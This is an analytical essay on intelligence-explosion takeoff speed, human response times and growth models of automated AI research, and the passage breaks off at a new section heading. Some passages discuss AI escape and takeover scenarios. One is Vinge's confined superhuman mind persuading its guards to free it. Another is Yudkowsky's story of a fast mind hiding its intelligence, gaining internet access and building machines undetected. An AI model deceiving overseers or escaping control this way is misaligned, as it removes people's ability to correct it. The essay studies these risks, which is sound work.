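# Could Humans Follow, Influence or Survive a Fast Intelligence Explosion?

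## The argument and where it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. Writers on the subject usually expect it to end in superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Some add that the process could run so quickly, and produce minds so unlike human ones, that people could neither follow it nor change its course, and that humanity would therefore probably not survive. That conclusion rests on several claims that are easily mistaken for one because they have long been made together. The history of the idea helps to distinguish them.

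As of December 2026, no AI system is superintelligent in this sense. But the strongest ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some famous open problems in mathematics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, which is an early and partial form of the feedback.

### Good's intelligence explosion

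The worry about machines more intelligent than people is older than the argument for an intelligence explosion. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who asked in 1951 where people would be if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. Turing thought that even if people could control such machines, perhaps by cutting the power at well-chosen moments, the species ought to "feel greatly humbled". He did not describe machines improving themselves in that passage.

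I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added self-improvement to the argument. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) begins with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby should then cost many times as much, and one with that of the baby Newton only a small percentage more. The builders educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that point Good expected an "explosive" development in science, which a note to the essay defines as far faster than any before it in any science. By that definition, the explosion could still last years. Good imagined medicine making giant strides every month while human scientists played a lesser role. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a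 ceiling but thought it probably didn't, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

The version of the argument people quote today comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

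Good's argument gives a reason to expect that each machine could design a better one, but it doesn't specify how long each round would take or whether the rounds would get harder. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which is close to the reverse of what many people now use the argument for. But as early as 1959 he thought that such machines might bring either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. The 1965 paper also has a first hint of the idea that people might not understand what comes later. Machines would design the later machines, Good wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

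### Vinge's Singularity

The argument's ideas about speed and strangeness come mostly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He added, more cautiously, that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years from now.

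Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which minds greater than human drive events and existing models of the future fail. The mathematician Stan Ulam had earlier recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman minds essential to the idea. He listed several ways such minds could arise, including AI programs, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

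Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be fast. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests a change by letting creatures live or die with it. People can test changes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge reasoned that machines running such simulations faster still would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. The change would come "perhaps in the blink of an eye" and be "beyond any hope of control". When he discussed what the world might look like a month or two afterwards, or a day or two, he admitted that he had only analogies to go on.

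Vinge argued separately that humans would lose control. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or building rules into them. Vinge compared a confined machine to a prisoner in a house whose masters think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Over some years of his own time, Vinge thought, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would also set him free. (Vinge called a mind that is only faster than a human's weakly superhuman, and kept "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in kind.) He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. He also expected competition to defeat laws against building such machines, since a ban would only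 determine who built them first.

Vinge wrote that the outcome could be "pretty bad" and that the extinction of the human race is "one possibility", though the essay puts no probability on it. It also describes a best case in which humans become their own successors and treat kindly those who choose to stay as they are. Vinge compared the change to an avalanche, since even the largest has a small trigger. He argued that the people who start it can choose the initial conditions, although they may not know which nudge is the right one.

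### Three claims under one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to critique the idea, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and a two-week argument followed on a mailing list. The most useful comment here came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and appears in a later reprint, Brin and colleagues' *Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Bostrom complained that writers used "the singularity" for at least three different things, and he named each one. Verticality is a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman AI. Unpredictability is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can work out directly from physics.

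One of these can be true without the others. Superintelligence might arrive over several decades, without Verticality. Some other technology might make progress very fast; Bostrom expected advanced nanotechnology to do this even without superintelligence. Verticality and Superintelligence might also both be true in a world whose outlines people could still foresee.

Bostrom thought that last case quite likely. A superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, and those values would come from the people who built it, so one could start predicting what the world would be like by asking what those people valued. The prediction could fail if a serious mistake by the builders gave the machine values that nobody intended. Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, but he found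 it hard to imagine why anybody would build one. Much of the later disagreement is about whether that kind of mistake is a rare accident or the default outcome. The work of avoiding it is now called alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what its makers or humanity want.

He also had a practical objection to Unpredictability. The claim is very strong, because it rules out knowledge of the world after the Singularity, whether now or later. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not tell what their actions would lead to.

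Vinge softened his position considerably under this questioning. In his replies he reduced it to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He now treated verticality as a plausible side effect. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim that superhuman minds are unknowable, but he said that he had no decisive argument for it and that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but remarked that Vinge still liked to use the word.

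Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and a "hard" takeoff is a short one. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Vinge (1998) still ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely future. The second most likely, he thought, was that there would be no Singularity because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. He called it foolish to bet on any of this. Definitions of the Singularity kept multiplying, and a decade later Sandberg (2009) reviewed many of them, from conceptual sketches to detailed models of economic growth.

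### The argument in steps

The pessimistic argument takes something from each of Bostrom's three claims and adds a premise about what the AI will want. Laid out in order, it looks like this:

1. Takeoff is shorter than human response time, the time people need to notice a change, decide what to do and carry it out.
2. People cannot understand what is happening.
3. So they cannot influence it.
4. Whether people survive then depends on aims and conditions that were already in place when takeoff began.
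5. Those aims and conditions are unlikely to favour people.

So human survival is unlikely.

Vinge's 1993 essay has versions of the first three premises, and its avalanche is a version of the fourth. Good's proviso about docility also belongs under the fourth. Both writers give less support for premise 5. The closest is Vinge's remark that competition would favour machines without strict safety rules, which is a reason for concern but doesn't establish a probability.

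Speed and incomprehension are separate reasons for thinking that people would lose their influence, and either might be true without the other. Premise 1, about speed, might be enough to establish step 3 on its own, since a driver can understand a skid and still have no time to correct it. Premise 2, about incomprehension, may not be enough without speed, because a patient who understands nothing about an operation can still refuse to have it. Step 4 is less bleak than it first looks. If it is right, people do have influence over the outcome, but they have to use it before takeoff starts.

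The argument depends most on premise 5. Without it, the conclusion is only "nobody knows", which is where a number of writers stop. Vinge's 1998 message said that the form of the post-human environment is "not at all specified or restricted", which is unnerving but still agnostic. The futurist Anders Sandberg, whom the novelist Damien Broderick quotes in the same collection as Bostrom, complained that many discussions close with the statement that nothing about the post-Singularity world is predictable, much as a believer might close one with the will of God. Hanson called the word "unknowable" a mental block. Both were complaining that people stopped thinking too early. Unpredictability also creates a logical problem for pessimists. Someone who holds it at full strength cannot also hold that people will probably be dead after the Singularity, because that is a prediction. Concluding that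 survival is unlikely requires some knowledge, either of the goals AI systems tend to have or of how few possible futures include people, and anyone who has that knowledge cannot call the future wholly unknowable.

People may be in danger even if one of the premises is false. A slow takeoff that everybody understood could still end in catastrophe. Vinge sketched a story in which people have plenty of influence, at least until the end, but use it badly. Two states race to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed wins for good. They spy on each other, the race comes down to its last hours, and somebody takes a very big risk. Vinge thought that this "might be a real extinction event".

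### Extinction and disempowerment

"Survival" here means only that the human species does not go extinct. Disempowerment is a different outcome, in which humans live on but permanently lose control over their future. The first three steps of the argument are about influence, so they can establish disempowerment at most, and only if the loss of influence is permanent. The loss might last only as long as the takeoff. For example, if an AI came out of a two-week takeoff with the goal of doing what people asked, people would be in charge afterwards, even though nobody could have stopped it during those two weeks.

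Vinge describes several futures in which people survive but are not in charge, and some sound much more pleasant than others. In 1993 he wrote that extinction "may not be the scariest possibility", and asked readers to consider how people treat animals. He imagined minds of roughly human ability working as components inside larger ones, some of them only processing signals. In his hopeful case, people who stay as they are would be treated kindly and perhaps given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". In the 1998 replies Vinge also mentions a scenario from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which old-style humans keep the Earth while competition is fierce everywhere else.

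These distinctions matter when people estimate the danger, because an estimate that sounds optimistic can be consistent with one that sounds pessimistic. Suppose one person gives humanity a 90 percent chance of survival, and another sees a 60 percent chance that people permanently lose control, through either extinction or disempowerment. They agree completely if both expect a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 50 percent chance of disempowerment without extinction.

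## What it means for a takeoff to be too fast

The first premise of the pessimistic argument compares how long takeoff lasts with how long people need to respond to it. Most writing about takeoff speed covers only the length of takeoff, which writers measure in two quite different ways.

### Calendar time and doubling time

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts takeoffs by calendar time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The scale is evidently rough, since it has no class for a takeoff of three weeks. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, notes that the class matters because it affects which responses are feasible. But people have not agreed on when a takeoff begins and ends, because an AI can be far above human level at one task and below it at another.

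In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that avoids this problem by looking at the economy. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes the test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would require much faster growth than today's. At roughly the recent rate of 3 percent a year, world output takes about 23 years to double, and doubling in four years requires about 19 percent. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner, because weaker systems would already be transforming the economy before superintelligence arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI risk, favours the fast view and called this framing disingenuous.

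AI Impacts, a research group, applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of world output going back to prehistory and found only two apparent exceptions to slow growth in Christiano's sense. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC without an earlier doubling inside 24,000 years, though the records for that period are sparse. A takeoff that failed Christiano's test would therefore have no precedent in the last five thousand years. The test detects sudden acceleration relative to earlier growth, even if the growth is slow by the calendar. The first exception took a thousand years, too long for any one person to notice, and fails the test only because growth before it was so much slower.

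A takeoff can therefore be slow on one scale and fast on the other. Suppose world output doubles between 2030 and 2034, and in 2036 an AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a weekend. This takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's. World output may also be a poor guide to who is in control. An AI system might gain power over an army or a government before it had much effect on production, and the last chance to act would then pass while economic statistics looked normal.

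### A smooth curve can still be steep

People often confuse "fast" with "discontinuous". CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats speed as how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and continuity as a measure of "surprise". Progress is continuous if it follows a trend that people could have extrapolated, however steep the trend.

The blogger Scott Alexander had taken some comfort that each new AI model was only somewhat better than the last. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoff, replied in Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. He agreed that progress had been continuous and fairly predictable, and he didn't particularly expect the trend to break, but he still thought AI could go from matching human experts at AI research to being able to overthrow humanity in less than a year. Alexander came to accept at least the distinction between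 continuous and slow. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he compared Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

A takeoff can be smooth and still be too fast for people to respond to. Suppose people need six months to respond to any problem they find in an AI. If the AI's ability, on some suitable scale, doubles steadily every year, it will be about 1.4 times as able by the time they respond, and a safety measure designed for the old system may still suit the new one. If its ability grows just as steadily but doubles every month, it will be 64 times as able, and the measure would suit it only with some luck.

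A sudden jump, on the other hand, can leave plenty of time. CeSIA cites nuclear weapons as a discontinuity because the first ones were far more powerful than any earlier explosive. Yet the United States had the bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and governments spent decades working out what to do about it. Continuity mostly helps people see a change coming, while speed determines how much they can do once it has begun. When change is continuous, people who trust the trend can start preparing early, which partly makes up for a fast takeoff.

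### Noticing, deciding and acting

A takeoff is too fast if people need more time to respond than they have between the first sign of danger they could recognise and the last moment when acting would make a difference. That period is longer than the takeoff itself if people recognise the danger before the takeoff starts, and shorter if the early stages are hidden or if people can no longer influence the AI by the halfway point.

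Emergency software fixes are among the quickest organised responses to a technical threat, but noticing the threat can take up most of the time. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) describes a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing websites, that attackers seem to have exploited from 23 February. A researcher reported it privately around mid-April, roughly seven weeks later, and the company released a fix on 28 April, about two weeks after the report.

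Deciding can take even longer. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that in 2024 researchers found worrying bugs in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. The bugs were left unfixed because nobody could exploit them at the time. In 2026 another team, with some help from AI, worked out how to exploit them. The maintainers of small PHP projects are often volunteers, and the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) suggests they might ask for up to two weeks just to make a first assessment of a reported flaw.

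The fix for the PHP bugs came out on 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and mass activity to shortly after the release. Website operators still had to install the fix, and according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), they spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had arrived. Whittaker reports that people still largely averted a wave of mass hacks, which suggests that a slow and muddled response can be quick enough.

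In another case, the response itself gave defenders a deadline, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. WordPress, a widely used program for building websites, received an emergency fix on 17 July 2026. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) found that attackers were exploiting the flaw about an hour and a half later, before most administrators had read the notice.

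Larger institutions usually need months or years to act. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then tested and adjusted it for about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. A company can shorten that period by testing less. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Treaties vary even more in how long they take. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals responsible, took effect in January 1989. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions opened for signature in 1996 and still wasn't in force twenty-five years later.

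These speeds can vary, though. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests in under two weeks, and it took effect within three months. They had been discussing test bans on and off for years, so they had already settled much of it. People also settle much of any response when they prepare it in advance, for example by setting a standing rule about when to switch a system off.

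Whether a takeoff is too fast depends on the response people need to make. Two months is far too short to pass a law like the AI Act, but it would leave time for something like the Coronavirus Act if governments understood what was happening in the first few weeks. A one-day takeoff would leave time only for a response that somebody had already prepared. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for all these responses, several times if necessary, but people might still fail to agree on any of them.

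People may also respond in time but badly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. In that version, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if they had had only a day to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse locate the danger in technology speeding up while human thought and institutions don't, since people would notice no difference if everything sped up equally. They suggest this would be like living through normal progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

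### Fast minds and slow events

So far "fast" has described events, but many arguments about AI concern how fast a mind thinks. The confined mind in Vinge's 1993 essay runs a million times faster than the people guarding it, so it does about 2,700 years of thinking in a calendar day. If a guard takes ten seconds to answer a question, the mind waits nearly four months. Vinge guessed that it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own.

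In one day, the mind would have 2,700 years to plan, calculate, write software and decide what to say to the guard. But 2,700 years of history wouldn't happen in that day, because most of history isn't thinking. If the mind needed to grow some cells in a dish overnight, the wait would feel like more than a thousand years.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humanity on the faster side. The average person in the story is about as clever as a very bright person in our world. When stars begin to brighten and dim in sequence, people work out that the flickering is a series of pictures, which arrive ten years apart, and use them to infer the physics of another universe. Eventually they conclude that their own universe is a simulation on a computer there. Its makers turn out to be slow and not very bright. Humanity studies their psychology, hides its own intelligence, and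 persuades them to give it access to their internet. It then breaks into some computers, solves their version of protein folding, and sends orders to laboratories. An unsuspecting helper mixes some vials that came in the post, and the contents assemble themselves into tiny machines that build better machines, which let humanity act in the outside world.

All this takes half a billion years for the people and three days for the makers, who "never suspected a thing". The ratio is about 60 billion to one, some 60,000 times the ratio in Vinge's example.

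The story doesn't show that an AI could do this. Yudkowsky's immediate point was that a mind can learn a lot from very little evidence. He argued that even Einstein was far from using his observations efficiently, and that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam might consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. If he is even roughly right, a fast mind would need fewer experiments than human scientists, as well as less time to think about each one.

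Speed is also only part of the reason the makers lose. They might have shut the AI down in those three days if they had known what was happening, but nobody looked. Even a slow plan can succeed if it stays secret, because nobody starts to respond.

### What fast minds have to wait for

Max More, a philosopher who advocated using technology to enhance human beings, made the standard objection in the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised. He had no doubt that AI would reach human level, and he accepted that speeding it up afterwards would probably be easy, but he doubted that the world would then change within days or weeks. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To do anything on a large scale, it would also need money and the cooperation of other people, companies and machines, so it would mostly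 have to work at their pace. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before the benefits began to show up in productivity.

How much faster thinking speeds up a project depends on how much of the project is waiting. A project might take people ten years, with eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for experiments and deliveries. A mind a million times faster would do the thinking in about four minutes, but the project would still take two years, making it only five times faster overall. If Yudkowsky is right that a better thinker needs fewer experiments, the two years might shrink to one, or to a few months, but they wouldn't shrink to minutes unless almost all the experiments were unnecessary.

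Vinge's prisoner scenario holds up fairly well against the objection, because the prisoner can escape just by giving the guards persuasive advice, and the main delay is the time they take to read it and act on it. The objection applies more strongly to Yudkowsky's story, whose last steps are physical. Its characters have to wait for laboratories and the post, and they win within three days because the story lets a few vials of protein grow into an industry. More made an exception for something like this when he wrote that physical change would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence did. So More and Yudkowsky disagree less about the speed of thought than about how quickly thought can lead to machinery.

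The delays also vary with the kind of work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Attacks on software need no factory and can be quick, as the ninety minutes in the WordPress case suggest. More's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would rebuild the world's industry in a week, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could get into the world's computers in that time. The objection applies to takeoff itself only to the extent that AI research has to wait for chips and long experiments, and that extent is part of the dispute over whether an intelligence explosion would be that fast.

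If an AI has to wait for slow companies and governments to act, so does anybody who wants them to stop it. The delays More describes therefore help people only if they last longer than the human response takes. In the ten-year project above, the waiting left two years. That would be enough time for a software fix, an emergency law or a treaty like the one of 1963, but not for a law like the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years.

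## Whether an intelligence explosion would be that fast

An intelligence explosion could take months or decades, depending mostly on how much harder AI research gets as AI improves and how much of the research has to wait for computing power. Nobody has measured either of these well.

The fastest intelligence explosion would involve only software. A new chip factory takes years to build, but a laboratory can use a better training method immediately on the chips it already owns. Most detailed studies of speed therefore assume that AI does all the research while the number of chips stays fixed.

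### How the feedback works

A laboratory could run many copies of its best model as researchers. Each copy would think of a change, such as a better way to choose training data, then write the code, test the change on a small model and study the results. The laboratory would build its next model with the changes that worked. The next round of research would then get more done on the same chips, either because each copy of the new model would need less computing power, so more copies could run, or because each copy would be a better researcher.

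Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three links. A more capable model has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to increase total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce a more capable model. Any of these links may be weak. A model might write code very well but choose bad experiments, so people still have to direct it. Copies of the model might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Or the remaining discoveries might be so hard that doubling the effort yields very little progress.

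### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for research of this kind. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do, and let R be research effort. Then

dS/dt = c · S^(1−β) · R^λ

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get as software gets better. In a fully automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips, the software is also the workforce, so R is proportional to S and the equation becomes

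dS/dt = c · S^(1−β) · S^λ

Dividing by S gives a growth rate of c · S^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is larger than β. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last.

If β = 1, so that r equals λ, and the first doubling takes three months, each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. At r = 2 each takes half as long as the last, so the doublings take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, and their total never exceeds six months. At r = 1.2 each takes 87 percent as long as the last, and the total never exceeds about 23 months. At r = 0.8 each takes about 15 percent longer than the last, so software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

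| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 months | 4 hours | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 26 days | 17 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.8 | 3.4 months | 10 months | 5 years |

Taken literally, the equation gives absurd results when r is above 1. At r = 2, the twentieth doubling takes fifteen seconds, and software becomes infinitely good at the end of the sixth month. Physical limits would stop this growth long before that. A chip performs a limited number of operations each second, and every task needs at least some operations, so there is a limit to how efficient software can become. Testing a new method also takes time, because large training runs last weeks or months. As software approaches these limits, r falls below 1 and growth slows. The equation doesn't include these limits, so anyone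 forecasting with it has to guess where they lie.

All the times in the table scale with the first doubling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves, ranging from six to eight months. For the first doubling to take three months, software progress would already have to be two to three times as fast as that. If the first doubling took a year instead, the whole process would take up to two years at r = 2 and nearly eight at r = 1.2.

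In the model, a takeoff of days could also happen inside an explosion of months. At r = 2, the first five doublings take nearly all of the six months, and the next five take less than six days. AI might be able to do all AI research at the start and still be worse than people at much else. If it reached human level more generally only after the fifth doubling, a takeoff measured from that point would take days, although people would have had almost six months of warning.

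None of this shows how intelligent the AI would be. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might only allow a thousand times as many copies of the same AI researcher to run. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human ability from superintelligence, or whether more efficient software is enough to get there.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on diminishing returns

Hanson objected in 1998 that improvements get harder because people tend to find the easiest ones first. A machine that is slightly better at research therefore also faces slightly harder problems. In the growth model, this rising difficulty means a high β. Whether the machine speeds up depends on whether its research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, which Good's original argument doesn't settle.

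Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts, which they published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve those same tools repeatedly, and to keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but Hanson counted at most three times in history when a burst of mutual improvement substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

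Hanson knew of nothing closer to UberTool than the work of the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart's team deliberately used its own tools to build better ones, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that an effective tool usually needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

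Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case differed because the team's tools got better, but the brains that did most of the inventing stayed the same. When an AI redesigns itself, the inventor improves too. He expected such a process either to peter out quickly or to explode. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts in the debate, he argued that anything in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

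The growth model supports this only in part. Steady growth requires r to be exactly 1, but when r is close to 1, growth neither fades nor explodes immediately. In the worked example, a thousandfold gain takes seventeen months at r = 1.2 and five years at r = 0.8. Both are very fast by historical standards, but far longer than a weekend. If the physical limits lie near a thousandfold gain, they would stop growth at r = 1.2 before it became much faster.

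In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked how much more capable a mind becomes by using its present ability to improve itself. He compared this process with a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission sets off more than one other on average. His main evidence that the gains might be large came from human evolution. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzees' and far more capable, yet natural selection took only a few million years to produce them from the brains of the ancestors we share with chimpanzees. He saw no sign that each improvement had taken much longer than the one before, as it should have if better brains were rapidly getting harder to find.

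This is indirect evidence against very steep diminishing returns. Natural selection makes blind changes to genes, and a training method may run out of easy improvements much sooner than a genome does. Selection for intelligence may also have grown stronger once language and tools made it more useful, which would hide some of the growing difficulty of increasing it further.

Recent AI progress fits Hanson's picture of many small insights quite well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models by combining each year's public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Improving data mostly means collecting, extracting and filtering text, which sounds more like the work of a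 large community than a single flash of insight. But a laboratory that could run a hundred thousand AI researchers would have its own large community. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against a fast explosion started by one machine working alone than against one started at the large companies that now build AI.

### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate r by comparing how quickly software had become more efficient with how quickly research effort had grown. In image recognition, which has some of the best records, efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times each time research effort doubled. This figure needs adjusting before it can be applied to an automated laboratory. One reason to raise it is that better software makes AI more capable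 as well as cheaper to run. Two reasons to lower it are that improvements may become harder to find and that the number of chips would no longer grow along with the number of researchers.

Forethought's central estimate of r is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the worked example, a thousandfold gain would take less than four months at the top of that range and about thirty years at the bottom. The estimate is evidence that an explosion is possible, but it barely constrains how long it would take.

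In a second Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden combined the range for r with guesses about how much faster software progress would be as soon as AI had taken over the research (between two and 32 times) and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They ran a simulation many times with different values and measured the results in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting progress from both software and chips.

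They estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Three years is roughly the time between the release of GPT-4 and the models of early 2026. They calculated these percentages from ranges that are themselves judgements, and somebody who thinks r is probably below 1 would get much lower percentages.

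*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) addresses the same question with a series of increasingly detailed models. Two of its nine authors are from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and they explain in a research note (METR, 2026) that they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate. The paper defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that AI systems can keep up without any growth in human labour or training compute (the computing power used to train models). Whether this happens once AI does all the research depends on how strongly each part of the loop responds to the part before it. Some earlier writers had assumed that full automation would be enough. In a simple loop, the responses have to multiply to more than 1 for progress to accelerate. For example, if a 10 percent better model supplies 20 percent more research effort, but 20 percent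 more effort makes the next model only 6 percent better, the responses are 2 and 0.3. They multiply to 0.6, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

### Whether scarce computing power would stop the loop

A thousand AI researchers can have a thousand ideas in a day, but they may have enough chips to test only ten. If testing is the bottleneck, adding more researchers achieves very little.

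In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the scarcer of the two eventually limits progress. They collected data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so they could measure how far the companies had shifted towards it. A large shift would suggest that one can easily replace the other.

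Their first estimate was 2.58, which would let an explosion go ahead on a fixed number of chips. For the second, they counted how many experiments at nearly full size a company could run. Such experiments used far more computing power in 2024 than in 2014 because the largest models had grown enormously, and the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, so it is most naturally read as zero, meaning that extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Data from the same four companies therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

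A middle position is that scarce chips would weaken the loop without stopping it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the speed of AI research might be roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 (cited in Kwa, 2026). If r would be 2 when labour and computing power grow together, it would then be 1.1 when only labour grows. At that value, the doublings in the worked example could take up to 45 months in total, compared with six.

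Some improvements also work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Much past progress in software may have depended on growth in computing power in this way. If so, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would find fewer improvements. Davidson accepts that this counts against a software explosion, but he thinks the effect is small if companies measure progress every few months at close to their current scale, which he guesses they do.

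In practice, the number of chips won't stay fixed. Kwa estimates that it is growing about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies the effective research input by 1.6 each year even without better AI researchers. That could keep progress fast if the software loop turned out to be weak, although the pace would then depend on factories and power stations.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

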